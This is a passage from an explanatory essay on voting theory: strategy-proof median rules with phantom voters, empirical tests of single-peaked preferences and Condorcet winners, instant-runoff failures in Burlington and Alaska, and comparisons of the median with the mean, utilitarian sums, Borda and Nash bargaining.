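| 1 | 3 | 70 | 2 |
| 0 | 4 | 100 | 1 |

With two phantoms at each end, the phantoms cancel out and leave the ordinary median.

*New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) gives a proof that shows where the phantoms come from. Suppose a strategy-proof rule picks 40 when one member reports 70. The rule must still pick 40 if that member reports 100 instead. If the outcome rose, some voter with a peak of 70 would gain by reporting 100. If it fell, a voter with a peak of 100 would gain by reporting 70.

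The outcome therefore stays the same if we move every report above it to the top of the range and every report below it to the bottom. So the rule's outcomes for extreme reports determine all its other outcomes. Under an anonymous rule, only the number of people at the top matters. For five members, that leaves six cases, from nobody at the top to all five. Efficiency determines the outcome in the two unanimous cases, and the outcomes in the other four are the phantoms.

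The total number of positions, 2n - 1, is always odd, so the method also works for an even number of voters. Suppose a sixth member joins with a peak at 60. With three phantoms at the bottom and two at the top, the median is 40, the lower of the two middle peaks. Averaging the two middle peaks to get 50 would reward lying, because the member at 40 could report 20 and bring the outcome down to 40.

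### How much agreement a change requires

The positions of the phantoms determine how many people must support an increase. For spending to reach a given amount, the number of members who want at least that much must exceed the number of phantoms below it by at least one. If all four phantoms are at the bottom, spending rises only as far as everyone agrees, while if two are at the bottom and two at the top, a majority is enough to raise it.

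Phantoms can also protect a status quo. If last year's budget was 50 and all four phantoms are at 50, the budget changes only if all five members want to move it in the same direction. With one phantom at the bottom, two at 50 and one at the top, agreement among four members is enough.

The consortium that ran Iran's oil industry after 1954 used a rule of this type to set yearly output. Each company named a level, and the consortium adopted the highest level that companies with at least 70% of the shares had matched or exceeded.

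Jennings and colleagues describe these rules with a curve that gives the share of voters required at each level, so the same rule applies however many people vote. If the required share rises steadily from 0% at the bottom of the range to 100% at the top, the phantoms are evenly spaced. For five voters and a range from 0 to 100, they are at 20, 40, 60 and 80. If three voters report 100 and two report 0, the outcome is 60, whereas the ordinary median would be 100.

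The evenly spaced version is the only strategy-proof rule that is proportional in this sense. If peaks are equally likely to fall anywhere in the range, it also has the smallest expected squared distance from people's peaks of any strategy-proof rule. It may therefore suit a group that likes the mean but can't rely on honest reports. But it doesn't always pick the Condorcet winner. In the last example, three of the five members would vote for 100 over 60.

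Whoever places the phantoms has some of the power of an agenda setter. If all four are at 90, our committee spends 90, although four of its five members want to spend less. The designer also has many rules to choose from. *Single-peaked domains with designer uncertainty* (Narayanan, 2021) gives a formula for the number of rules, which is 715 for five voters and ten options.

Placing equal numbers of phantoms at the two ends seems the best default. With an odd number of voters, only this arrangement always selects the Condorcet winner. *Peak-Robust Voting Rules* (Nakada and Yoshimura, 2026) argues that placing more phantoms at one end can be reasonable for a tax rate, where a planner may want to give more weight to people who favour higher revenue, but would be unacceptable for a choice between the political left and right. Even for taxes, it would be safer to agree on the split before anyone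 knows the peaks.

### Gaps in the range

Moulin's list is complete only if voters might hold any single-peaked preferences. *On Strategy-proofness and Symmetric Single-peakedness* (Massó and Moreno de Barreda, 2011) showed that more rules are strategy-proof if everyone is known to judge options only by distance from their peak. Under these additional rules, the outcome can jump from one position to another.

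Suppose nothing is available at a price between 30 and 55, and the committee adopts the available amount closest to the median peak. The median peak is 40, so the committee spends 30. If the member at 40 cares only about distance, they prefer 30 to 55 because it is closer. But if they would rather spend too much than too little, they could report 55 and get it.

Asking each member for their favourite available amount is simpler. Weymark (2011), in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, proved versions of Moulin's results for any set of positions on a line, including sets with gaps.

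### Voters who don't see that honesty is best

People may still lie under a strategy-proof rule if they don't realise that lying can't help them. In 2015, the economist Shengwu Li proposed a stricter standard called obvious strategy-proofness. It requires that whenever a person has to act, the worst possible outcome from honesty is at least as good as the best possible outcome from lying.

The median fails this test. If the member at 100 reports honestly, the others might all report 10, making the outcome 10. If that member instead reports 80, the others might all report 100, making the outcome 100. Someone who can't work through the cases one at a time may compare these outcomes and see a reason to lie, even though the comparison misleadingly assumes that the others behave differently in the two cases.

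Bade and Gonczarowski (2016) proved in *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness* that with three or more voters, no procedure for finding the median is obviously strategyproof, even if people answer in turn over several rounds. Among rules that always choose the peak at a fixed rank, only those that choose the lowest or highest peak can be obviously strategyproof.

A chair can find the lowest peak by starting at zero and slowly raising the figure until somebody says stop. A member whose peak is 40 has no reason to speak before the figure reaches 40, because each increase brings it closer to what they want. The procedure is easy to understand, but it gives our committee a budget of 10.

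The other rules that pass are mostly what Bade and Gonczarowski call "dictatorships with safeguards against extremism", in which one member chooses freely within a central range and needs other members' consent to go beyond it. For example, the member at 100 might be free to choose up to 60, while everyone else could veto anything higher. The committee would then spend 60. Honesty is obviously best for everyone under these rules, but one person has most of the power.

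It doesn't seem worth giving up the median for one of these rules. The behavioural evidence that Bade and Gonczarowski cite comes from auctions, where bidders seem to recognise more easily that honesty is best when a price rises step by step than when they submit sealed bids. It doesn't show how often people would misreport their peaks under a median rule. An ordinary majority vote between two options also fails Li's test, yet few people need persuading to vote for the option they prefer. Before giving up the median, a committee could try explaining to its members that a report beyond the median has the same effect however extreme it is.

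### Groups that coordinate their reports

In a large electorate, one report rarely changes the result under any rule, so coordinated lying is the greater danger. Elkind and colleagues note that when preferences are single-peaked, a rule that resists manipulation by individuals also resists manipulation by groups.

Suppose a group wants to raise the median above 40 by coordinating their reports. Nobody with a peak of 40 or less would join, because a higher budget would be worse for them. Everyone who would join has a peak above 40, so their honest reports are already above the median, and changing them can't raise it. In our committee, the members at 70 and 100 therefore gain nothing by planning their reports together.

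This protection doesn't cover bribes. If the member at 100 pays the member at 40 to report 70, the median becomes 70, and both may be better off once the payment is included. The protection can also fail when a committee takes a separate median on each of several issues, because members can trade concessions across issues.

### A designer who doesn't know the axis

A designer must know the order of the options to calculate a median, but a legislature that sets up a committee may not know which concern the committee's members will come to share. Narayanan studies a designer in this position, assuming that the voters know the axis and know that the others know it too, while each voter's ranking is private.

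The main requirement is that the rule must give the same outcome on any two axes that fit the same rankings. When there are more than three options and any axis is possible, this rules out every arrangement of phantoms except the ordinary median if the number of voters is odd, and rules out all of them if it is even.

The median peak can be found without knowing how the options are arranged from low to high, because it is the Condorcet winner, which depends only on how voters rank the options. Picking the lowest peak requires knowing which end is the bottom and which options are near it. With an even number of voters, there are two middle peaks, and choosing the lower or higher one also requires knowing which end is the bottom.

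Narayanan's proof uses a procedure in which each voter reports the axis, their preferences and a whole number. If all but one agree on the axis, the designer uses it. If not, whoever wrote the largest number gets their preferred option. This shows what is possible in theory, but a real committee seems unlikely to adopt it. The result is more useful as a reason to prefer the ordinary median when there is any doubt about the axis.

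If the designer collects complete rankings to test whether an axis exists, people can create a majority cycle by submitting false rankings, and the rule the committee uses to break the cycle may reward them.

### Missing rankings, extreme reports and safe lies

Nakada and Yoshimura (2026) make a case for the median that doesn't depend on everyone having a reason to be honest. They treat the reported peaks as data and require the choice to be robust in two ways. First, no rejected option should beat the chosen one in a majority vote, whatever the voters' unreported lower rankings are. Second, changing the most extreme peak at each end should not change the choice, as long as the peaks in between stay the same.

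They proved that with an odd number of voters and single-peaked preferences, the median is the only efficient rule that meets both requirements. In our committee, the middle three peaks, 20, 40 and 70, determine the outcome. A rule that always picks the second-lowest peak would also ignore the two extremes, but it would select 20, which loses to 40 in a majority vote.

Nakada and Yoshimura's result still assumes single-peaked preferences. In *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules*, Yoshimura (2026) drops this assumption and asks how many other people's reports a voter must know before a lie can be safe. A lie is safe if it can't lead to a worse outcome than honesty, whatever the remaining voters report, and might lead to a better one.

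Suppose Fudd ranks high first, low second and medium last. He is on a committee of five and learns that two members have reported low and one has reported medium, so high can no longer win. If he reports low, the outcome will be low. If he honestly reports high, the outcome will be medium unless the last member reports low. Since he prefers low to medium, lying can't leave him worse off.

Under the median rule, Fudd has to know at least three reports for this to happen. In general, the threshold is one more than the number of phantoms at whichever end has fewer. With five voters, it falls to two if three phantoms are at one end and one is at the other, and to one if all four are at the same end. When the number of voters is odd, the ordinary median has the highest threshold of all the rules on Moulin's list.

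Yoshimura also considers which preferences could ever give someone a reason to lie. By that measure the median looks worse, and is among the most manipulable rules on Moulin's list. With phantoms at both ends, any option can still win after one person has reported, so there are more situations in which a lie might help. Yoshimura's threshold also applies only to people who refuse to take any risk. Someone willing to gamble could lie based on a good opinion poll.

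The threshold therefore offers more protection in larger groups. Members of a committee of five may well know three colleagues' views, but a voter in an electorate of 1,001 would need to know 501 reports.

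## How well real votes fit the theorem

A real vote can match Black's theorem in one respect and not in another. Researchers have separately tested whether voters share an axis, whether a Condorcet winner exists, and whether that winner, if there is one, wins under the rule that decides the election. The answers to the three questions differ a good deal.

### Do ballots fit a single axis?

As of 2009, Conitzer knew of no empirical study of how often voters have single-peaked preferences. In *Multi-Dimensional Single-Peaked Consistency and Its Approximations*, Sui, Francois-Nienaber and Boutilier (2013) tested ballots from two constituencies in Ireland's 2002 general election, where voters rank the candidates. Using only the ballots that ranked every candidate, they searched for the axis that fits the most voters, and then for a good pair of axes.

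| | Dublin West | Dublin North |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 9 | 12 |
| Complete ballots | 3,800 | 3,662 |
| Ballots that fit the best single axis | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| Ballots that fit the best pair of axes found | 65.7% | 47.3% |

The single-axis test is hard to pass with so many candidates. Only 256 of the 362,880 possible rankings of nine candidates, or 0.07%, fit a given axis. The 2.9% is therefore still about 40 times what random ballots would give on an axis chosen in advance. A ballot can fail because one candidate near the bottom is out of place, and people may not care much about the order of their last few choices. Only about one voter in eight in Dublin West ranked all nine.

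The strictness of the test doesn't fully explain the poor fit. Incomplete ballots are easier to fit, because a candidate the voter left out can't violate the condition, but including them raised the share to only about 6% in each constituency. When Sui and colleagues ignored up to two candidates on each Dublin West ballot, they still needed 31 different axes to cover all the voters.

Two axes fit the Irish ballots much better than one, but the condition is also easier to meet with two, because a candidate is less likely to lie between two others on both axes than on one. Elkind and colleagues prove that, under one version of the condition, two axes can fit any set of rankings of up to four options. The Irish ballots are therefore good evidence against a single left-right line but only weak evidence for a two-dimensional model. Even if voters' preferences do fit two axes, majority cycles are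 still possible.

### Does discussion help?

People who don't start with a shared axis might find one by talking. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013), List, Luskin and colleagues tested this with deliberative polls. The organisers of such a poll interview a random sample of the public, invite them to spend a weekend discussing an issue in small groups and questioning experts, and then ask them the same questions again. The study covers nine polls and 13 issues, with 132 to 343 people ranking three to five options on each issue.

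One measure of fit is the largest share of people whose rankings fit a single axis. With three options, this share is at least two-thirds, because any axis fits two-thirds of people even when they are spread evenly over the six possible rankings. The minimum is one-third with four options and 2/15, or about 0.13, with five. These minimums assume that nobody is indifferent between options.

| How much attention the issue had received | Issues | Average share before | Average change |
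|---|---|---|---|
| Little (Texas electricity policies, tax sharing around New Haven) | 7 | 0.486 | +0.141 |
| Moderate (goals for Texas electricity) | 3 | 0.308 | +0.116 |
| A lot (British monarchy, Australian head of state, New Haven airport) | 3 | 0.751 | -0.006 |

Across all 13 issues, the average rise was 0.101, or about ten more people in every hundred. The biggest rise, from 0.515 to 0.803, was on the question of whether towns around New Haven should share their property-tax revenue. The four options had an obvious order, from full local control to compulsory sharing.

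The share rose by an average of 0.147 among participants who were better informed at the end of the weekend and by 0.052 among the rest. On the three prominent issues, it fell by 0.106 among the less informed.

Participants came closer to a shared axis without agreeing more on what to do. First choices became slightly more divided on average, and the Condorcet winner changed on eight of the 13 issues. List and colleagues think people came to agree on what they were disagreeing about. When discussing energy, for example, people may realise that the real choice is between cheap power and clean power, and place coal, gas and wind along that line.

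An experiment within the New Haven poll supports the idea that discussion caused the change. Half the participants discussed the airport first and half discussed tax sharing first, and most or all of the rise on tax sharing came around the time each half discussed it. But the researchers searched again for the best axis after each weekend, and on eight issues they found a different one, so a better fit doesn't prove that participants had the axis in mind. Some critics also object that a shared axis requires everyone to see the issue in the same terms, even people with different values.

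The rises were useful but left most groups far from meeting Black's condition of single-peaked preferences. In two Texas polls on five goals for electricity supply, only about a third of participants had single-peaked preferences on the best-fitting axis after discussion. Yet all 13 issues had an option that no other option beat, both before and after discussion. Groups evidently often have such an option even when their preferences are far from single-peaked.

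### How often majorities form a cycle

Three voters who rank three options at random produce a cycle 5.6% of the time. With a very large number of voters, the figure is about 8.8%.

To see where 8.8% comes from, consider the chance that A beats both B and C. A voter who ranks A first or last takes the same side in both votes, and a voter who ranks A in the middle splits. Two-thirds of voters therefore push the two results the same way and one-third push them apart, which gives a correlation of 2/3 - 1/3 = 1/3. In a large electorate the two margins follow a joint normal distribution, and the probability that both favour A is

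1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/(2π) ≈ 0.304

B and C each have the same chance as A of beating both rivals, so the probability that one of the three does is about 0.912. The probability of a cycle is therefore about 0.088, and it grows with the number of options.

These figures are a poor guide to real elections because they assume that all rankings are equally common. Every pairwise vote is then a tie on average, and chance decides who wins. Real electorates usually favor one option over the other. If 52% of a large population prefers A to B, only about one in 30,000 random samples of 10,000 people would have a majority for B. In an electorate of that size, a cycle is likely only if the population's majority preferences themselves form a cycle, or if at least one of the pairwise votes is very close.

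Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, counted Condorcet winners in the largest recent collection of ranked ballots.

| Votes | Number | With a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| United States elections | 538 | 99.6% |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 98.7% |
| Australian state and mayoral elections | 328 | 100% |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 73.6% |

Only 16 of the 1,936 elections (0.8%) had no Condorcet winner. The online polls are much smaller, and those with a Condorcet winner averaged 33 ballots and nine options. With so few voters, chance affects the results more, and exact ties are common enough to leave some polls without a Condorcet winner even when there is no cycle.

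Both American exceptions were close. In a 2021 Minneapolis city council race with about 10,000 voters, Cam Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73 votes, Worlobah beat Yusra Arab by 15, and Arab beat Gordon by 225. If eight people who ranked Worlobah just above Arab had swapped the two, Arab would have been the Condorcet winner. In a 2022 race for the Oakland school board, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. Hutchinson would have been the Condorcet winner if 24 people who ranked Manigo just above him had swapped the two.

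Cycles among candidates therefore seem rare enough that a large electorate can usually ignore them. The same may not be true of cycles among policy packages. Voters almost never rank such packages, and McKelvey and Schofield's theorems give more reason to expect cycles among them.

### Burlington and Alaska

A Condorcet winner can exist and still lose the election. Many of the American elections in these data use instant-runoff voting, which eliminates candidates and transfers their votes, and can squeeze out a centrist. According to *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (2023), instant-runoff voting almost always elects the Condorcet winner, but two exceptions have become famous.

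In the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, Kurt Wright, a Republican, had 33% of first choices, Bob Kiss of the Progressive Party had 29%, and Andy Montroll, a Democrat, had 23%. After the two weakest candidates were eliminated, Montroll was in last place, so he was eliminated too. Kiss then beat Wright.

In August 2022, Alaska held a special election for its seat in the House of Representatives. Mary Peltola, a Democrat, won 40% of first-choice votes, and the Republicans Sarah Palin and Nick Begich won 31% and 29%. Begich was eliminated, and Peltola then beat Palin.

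| Election | Pairwise vote | Approximate votes |
|---|---|---|
| Burlington | Montroll against Kiss | 4,100 to 3,500 |
| Burlington | Montroll against Wright | 4,600 to 3,700 |
| Burlington | Kiss against Wright | 4,300 to 4,100 |
| Alaska | Begich against Peltola | 87,900 to 79,500 |
| Alaska | Begich against Palin | 101,200 to 63,600 |
| Alaska | Peltola against Palin | 91,300 to 86,000 |

Montroll and Begich were the Condorcet winners, and both lost because of the squeeze on the centre. This can happen only to a candidate with little first-choice support. *The Australian Vote* (2025) proves that instant-runoff voting always elects a Condorcet winner who has more than a third of the votes at some point before elimination. While three or more candidates remain, the last-placed one can't have more than a third, so such a candidate reaches the final two and, as the Condorcet winner, wins.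 Montroll had about 29% when he was eliminated.

Alaska is a particularly clear case because its voters came close to meeting Black's condition. On the axis Peltola-Begich-Palin, a ballot violates the condition only if it ranks Begich last. About 132,000 people ranked at least two of the three candidates, and only about 8,300 of them, or 6%, ranked Begich last. Begich was the Condorcet winner but lost under the counting rule used.

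### Why candidates might move to the median

The ballot may also lack a candidate whose views are close to the median voter's. The best-known argument against this comes from the economist Harold Hotelling. In 1929 he observed that two competing shops on a street have reason to set up side by side, and suggested that political parties take similar positions for much the same reason. Anthony Downs developed the idea into a theory of elections in 1957.

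Suppose positions run from 0 to 100, the median voter is at 50, and everyone votes for the nearer of two candidates. If one candidate stands at 70, the other can win by standing at 60, because everyone below 65 will vote for them. The first candidate can then win by moving to any position between 40 and 60. A candidate can't be beaten at 50, and that is the only such position, so both should end up there.

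The prediction that candidates will actually adopt the median position takes several assumptions beyond Black's:

- There are only two candidates, and nobody else can enter.
- The candidates care only about winning.
- They know where the median voter is.
- They can take any position, and voters believe them.
- Everybody votes.

If two candidates both stand at the median of 50 and a third enters at 52, the newcomer gets everyone above 51, which can be nearly half the vote. The other two share the rest, so the newcomer wins under plurality voting. Caring about policy isn't enough on its own to keep two candidates apart, because someone who wants 80 enacted achieves nothing by standing at 80 and losing to a rival at 45. But Randall Calvert showed in 1985 that candidates who care about policy and are unsure where the median is will generally take different positions, since moving all the way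 to the expected median would mean giving up policy they value for only a slightly better chance of winning.

### Close races for the House

David Lee, Enrico Moretti and Matthew Butler tested the prediction in *Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?* (2004), using US House elections from 1946 to 1995. They measured how members voted with scores from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal pressure group. The scores run from 0 to 100, with 100 the most liberal.

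"Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?" (Lee, Moretti and Butler, 2004) compares US House districts that a Democrat barely won with districts that a Democrat barely lost. Luck plays a large part in such close races, so the two sets of districts should have similar voters. If candidates converged on the median voter's position, it would hardly matter to a district's voting record in Congress which party won. But the Democrats scored about 48 points higher than the Republicans on a 100-point scale of liberal voting compiled by Americans for Democratic Action.

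This rules out full convergence, but candidates might still move partway toward voters' preferences. To test that, the researchers looked at the next election, where the Democrats' chance of winning was 48 percentage points higher in districts they had barely won than in those they had barely lost. If candidates adjust to their electoral strength, both parties' candidates should be more liberal in the districts Democrats had barely won, since the Democrat can be more liberal with less risk of losing and the Republican has to compete.

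Members from the narrowly Democratic districts scored 21.2 points higher after the next election. But the greater number of Democrats among them accounts for about 22.8 points (0.48 × 47.6). That leaves an effect of -1.6 points from candidates changing position, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Lee and colleagues concluded that voters choose between the policies on offer without much altering them.

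The scores reflect a small number of votes picked by a pressure group, and party leaders in Congress may push members further apart than their campaigns were. The test also concerns changes in a party's strength within similar districts, so it doesn't show that a Democrat in a conservative district votes like one in a liberal district. Still, a gap of 48 points between members chosen by near-identical electorates is hard to reconcile with Downs's model.

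Voters do seem to reward moderation. Andrew Hall (2015), in *What Happens When Extremists Win Primaries?*, compared House primaries that extreme candidates barely won with ones they barely lost. Nominating the extremist lowered the party's share of the general election vote by about 9 to 13 percentage points and its chance of winning the seat by 35 to 54 points. So Downs appears to be right that candidates gain votes by moving towards the median, but wrong that they can be counted on to do it.

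### Why the median position loses

Primaries are a common explanation. They break the condition that nobody controls the agenda, because a small group of party supporters decides which two options everyone else can choose between. If the Democratic primary selects its own median at 30 and the Republican primary selects its own at 70, the theorem holds within each primary, but voters in the general election can't choose 50. Hall's results show how much a nomination can matter. But Eric McGhee and colleagues found in 2014 that states with primaries open to all voters elected legislators about as extreme as states with closed ones, so changing who may vote in primaries seems to do little. Party primaries also can't explain Begich's defeat, because Alaska had replaced them with a single primary for all candidates.

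The proof still holds when some citizens don't vote, but the median that matters is then the median among those who do. Anthony Fowler estimated in 2013 that compulsory voting in Australia raised turnout by 24 percentage points and the Labor Party's share of the vote by 7 to 10 points, so the median among people who choose to vote can be well away from the median among all citizens. Turnout could therefore explain why both parties stand to one side of public opinion, but not why they stand far apart from each other, unless people at the extremes stay at home when their party moves to the centre. That behaviour would violate Downs's assumption that everybody votes.

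The theorem also assumes that candidates care only about winning. This assumption fails because candidates need activists to donate and volunteer, those activists mostly want a particular policy, and many candidates were activists themselves. Voters may then doubt a candidate's promise to govern from the centre, whereas the theorem assumes that candidates can take any position and be believed. This explanation fits the House evidence best, because it predicts that members will vote according to their own or their party's views however close the race was.

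With several issues, the options do not all lie on one axis, and there may be no median position to move to. The Irish ballots suggest that this is common. But this alone does not convincingly explain a wide and lasting gap between two parties. Two parties that only want to win should still end up in the uncovered set, which is near the centre when voters' ideal points are spread fairly evenly.

Most of these problems come from electing people who then decide policy. They matter less when a group votes directly on the policy, as the laboratory committees and small school districts did. It still matters who takes part and whether the options differ along only one axis.

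## What the median leaves out and how other methods compare

A group can meet all of Black's conditions and still have reasons to prefer an outcome other than the median. Suppose five tenants are deciding how many hours a week to keep their courtyard quiet. Three want 0 hours, and two who work nights want 10. The median is 0, so the night workers get nothing, while the mean would give them 4 hours.

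### Median or mean

As in the budget example, the choice depends on whether total distance or total squared distance better reflects what people lose.

| Outcome | Hours | Total distance | Total squared distance | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0 | 20 | 200 | 10 |
| Mean | 4 | 24 | 120 | 6 |
| Midpoint of the lowest and highest peaks | 5 | 25 | 125 | 5 |

A night worker might cope easily with one hour less quiet than they want but badly with ten hours less. In that case, squared distance is the better measure, and 4 scores better on it.

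A group that prefers the mean can't just average people's reports, because people could exaggerate to pull the average toward what they want. *Strategyproof Location on a Network and the mini-Sum-of-Squares Objective* (Feldman and Wilf, 2011) proves that the median's total squared distance is never more than twice the minimum, and that no strategy-proof rule can guarantee better without using chance. *Approximately Optimal Mechanisms for Strategyproof Facility Location* (Feigenbaum, Sethuraman and Ye, 2013) extends this to losses that grow faster than the square of distance. If losses grow with the cube of distance, for example, the median's total can be up to four times the minimum, and again no strategy-proof rule can guarantee better without using chance.

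Two people with peaks at 0 and 1 show why. Total squared distance is 1 at either peak and 0.5 halfway between them, so a rule that guarantees less than twice the minimum has to pick something strictly between the peaks. Suppose it picks 0.6. If the peaks are instead 0 and 0.6, the rule must again pick something strictly between them, but the person at 0.6 can get exactly 0.6 by reporting 1.

Randomization helps a little. Feldman and Wilf's rule adopts the mean with probability one-half and otherwise adopts the peak of a randomly chosen person. If a night worker whose peak is 10 reports 20, the mean rises from 4 to 6, which brings the outcome 1 hour closer to their peak on average, since the rule uses the mean only half the time. But there is also a one in ten chance that the rule adopts the false report and overshoots by 10 hours, which moves the outcome 1 hour further away on average. The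 two effects cancel out, so someone who cares only about average distance gains nothing by lying.

On average, this rule's total squared distance is one and a half times the minimum, which is 180 for the tenants, compared with 200 for the median. When peaks are more evenly spread, it does much worse than the median, whose total for the budget committee was only 6% above the minimum. Adding evenly spaced phantom voters would be simpler for the tenants. If the permitted range is 0 to 10 hours, the median of the real and phantom votes is 4 hours, and tenants still can't gain by misreporting their preferences.

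The mean has another advantage when a decision involves several issues and every option loses a majority vote to some other option. Caplin and Nalebuff give conditions under which no alternative can win a 64% majority against the mean voter's favourite. A group that requires 64% for any change could therefore settle on that option.

### A mild majority and an intense minority

A list of peaks doesn't show how much each person cares. Kendall and Carey (1968), in *The “Intensity” Problem and Democratic Theory*, imagine two couples deciding after dinner whether to play bridge, go to the movies, listen to chamber music or chat. Mr. Smith is tired and can't face bridge, but if the other three slightly prefer it, they outvote him.

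Judged by total gains and losses, majority rule gives the wrong answer more often when the majority is small. If the tenants have to choose between 0 and 10 hours, the night workers' choice gives the better total when they care, on average, more than one and a half times as much as the other three. Against a majority of 51%, the minority would need to care about 4% more. Against a majority of 90%, it would need to care nine times as much. So a large majority is probably right by this standard even if nobody has measured how strongly people feel, but a bare majority may well be wrong.

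Economists have worked out when majority voting leads to the efficient amount of public spending. Suppose five households share the cost of a park equally, and another hectare would cost $500, or $100 each. They are willing to pay up to $40, $60, $80, $200 and $300 for it. Together they value the hectare at $680, more than it costs, but three of them vote against it. The other two could compensate the three for their losses, which total $120, and still come out ahead. Bergstrom (1981), in *When Does Majority Rule Supply Public Goods Efficiently?*, credits Howard Bowen with showing that voting produces the efficient amount if everyone pays the same share and the amounts people would pay for a little more are symmetrically distributed, because the median amount then equals the mean. Unequal incomes can break the symmetry even when everyone has the same tastes, because a few rich households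 can pull the mean above the median.

Defenders of the median reasonably argue that people's claims about how strongly they feel are hard to check. Ignoring those claims protects the group from exaggeration but also disregards genuine needs, because the two look alike on a ballot. Using the median also avoids having to decide whether one person's lost sleep is worse than another's lost evening outdoors.

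The median also gives everyone's report equal weight, which most people expect of a vote. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, mention possible exceptions. Some people judging an AI system's answers may be more experienced than others, and some may have copied one another's opinions.

Rights can protect a minority without giving up the median. If the lease guarantees at least 3 quiet hours, the three tenants who wanted 0 now favour 3, the lowest amount allowed. Preferences are still single-peaked and no tenant can gain by misreporting theirs, but the outcome is 3. *Voting Squared* (2015) argues that judicially protected rights and supermajority rules "badly misfire", for example by causing gridlock or corruption. That criticism seems too sweeping for a simple minimum like this one. But rights have to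 be written in advance, so they can cover foreseeable harms, such as lost sleep, and not Mr. Smith's tiredness on a particular evening. Whoever writes them also gains some of an agenda setter's power.

Setting limits is also the best answer to the complaint that the median reflects what people want rather than what is right. If most people want to ban a minority's religion, the median policy will be a ban. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) raise this problem for AI systems that act on combined preferences, which may not match people's welfare or what is morally acceptable. Their objection applies to every method that takes preferences as they are. Counting intensity can make the problem worse by giving extra influence to a few people who hate the minority intensely.

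### Harsanyi's case for adding up utilities

Utilitarians would add up what each option is worth to each person and choose the option with the highest total. John Harsanyi defended this approach in his 1955 paper *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, after economists had largely abandoned it.

Harsanyi measured utility by choices between gambles. Suppose Ann likes bananas most and coconuts least. If she is indifferent between getting an apple for sure and a gamble with a 70% chance of a banana and a 30% chance of a coconut, then an apple has a utility of 0.7 for her, on a scale where a coconut is 0 and a banana is 1. Expected utility theory then values any gamble at the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

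Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out the theorem's conditions:

- Each person's ranking of gambles follows expected utility theory.
- The group's ranking does too.
- If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good for the group, and if it is also better for someone, it is better for the group.

Under the assumptions of Harsanyi's theorem, the group's ranking must follow a weighted sum of people's utilities. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a simple proof using coin tosses. Ann would like an apple, Bob would like a strawberry, and both dislike coconuts. In the first gamble, the coin decides whether both get their fruit or both get coconuts. In the second, it decides who gets their fruit and who gets a coconut. Each person has a 50% chance of their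 fruit in both gambles, so the gambles are equally good for Ann and for Bob, and therefore for the group.

Let the outcome with two coconuts have a group value of 0. Half the value of giving both people their fruit must then equal half the value of giving only Ann hers plus half the value of giving only Bob his. Doubling everything, the value of pleasing both is the sum of the values of pleasing each alone. When only Ann's fruit varies, the group has to rank gambles as she does, so her part of the sum is her utility times a fixed weight. The same goes for Bob:

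group value = (Ann's weight × Ann's utility) + (Bob's weight × Bob's utility)

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Multiplying all of Ann's utilities by ten would change none of her choices, but it would make her count ten times as much if the weights stayed the same. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) points out that equal weights mean nothing until someone gives meaning to the scale of each person's utilities. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) derives equal weights by adding another condition. It seems that the comparison between people that Arrow rejected must enter through either the weights or an assumption that fixes them.

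Critics also question the conditions. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that tossing a coin for a prize only one person can have seems fairer than handing it to Ann, but a sum may rate the two equally. The condition about what is better for everyone can mislead when people disagree about the facts. Ann and Bob might both want to settle a dispute by fighting because each is 90% sure of winning, though they can't both be right. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) notes that the theorem implicitly assumes everyone uses the same probabilities and fails if they don't.

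Amartya Sen and John Weymark accepted the mathematics of Harsanyi's theorem but denied that it supports utilitarianism, since a number inferred from preferences between gambles may not measure well-being. Greaves replies that "well-being" had no precise numerical meaning before Harsanyi gave it one. Small departures from the theorem's conditions matter less, because *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that if a group nearly respects what everyone agrees on, its ranking is close to one given by a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

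The complaint that the median ignores intensity can hold even without comparing different people's feelings. Suppose the tenants face many choices between two options, and each tenant is in the minority on 40% of them. A tenant loses 20 when outvoted and gains 10 when winning with the majority. On average, majority rule then leaves each tenant 2 worse off per decision than letting the minority win (0.6 × 10 - 0.4 × 20 = -2). Judging only by their own gains and losses, every tenant would therefore prefer a rule that counted intensity. If the same two tenants lose every time, this argument fails, and somebody has to compare one tenant's losses with another's gains.

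### Other rivals

**The Borda count** scores options by their places in people's rankings. Suppose three voters have the ranking A-B-C and two have B-C-A. A is the median voter's favourite and beats B by 3 to 2, but B wins the Borda count by 7 points to 6. This could be a sensible compromise, since B is nobody's last choice. But someone might have added C to the list as a near-copy of B, and without C, A would have won by 3 points to 2. The rankings alone don't show whether B won because of an intense preference for it or because the list was padded. Conitzer and colleagues consider this a serious weakness for choosing between chatbot answers, many of which are nearly identical, and note that some standard training methods use the Borda count implicitly.

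**Helping the worst-off first** means choosing the option under which the worst-off person does best. The philosopher John Rawls argued that people would choose this principle if they didn't know who in society they would be. Harsanyi had used much the same thought experiment to argue for the sum. If distance measures how badly off the tenants are, the answer is 5 hours, the midpoint of the two extreme peaks. It would still be 5 if 999 tenants wanted 0 and one wanted 10. Tenants can also gain by lying, since a night worker who wants 10 hours can get them by reporting 20.

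**Nash bargaining**, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, measures how much each person would gain compared with what happens if the group fails to agree, multiplies the gains together and chooses the option with the largest product. Multiplying one person's utilities by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the choice stays the same and nobody has to compare utilities between people.

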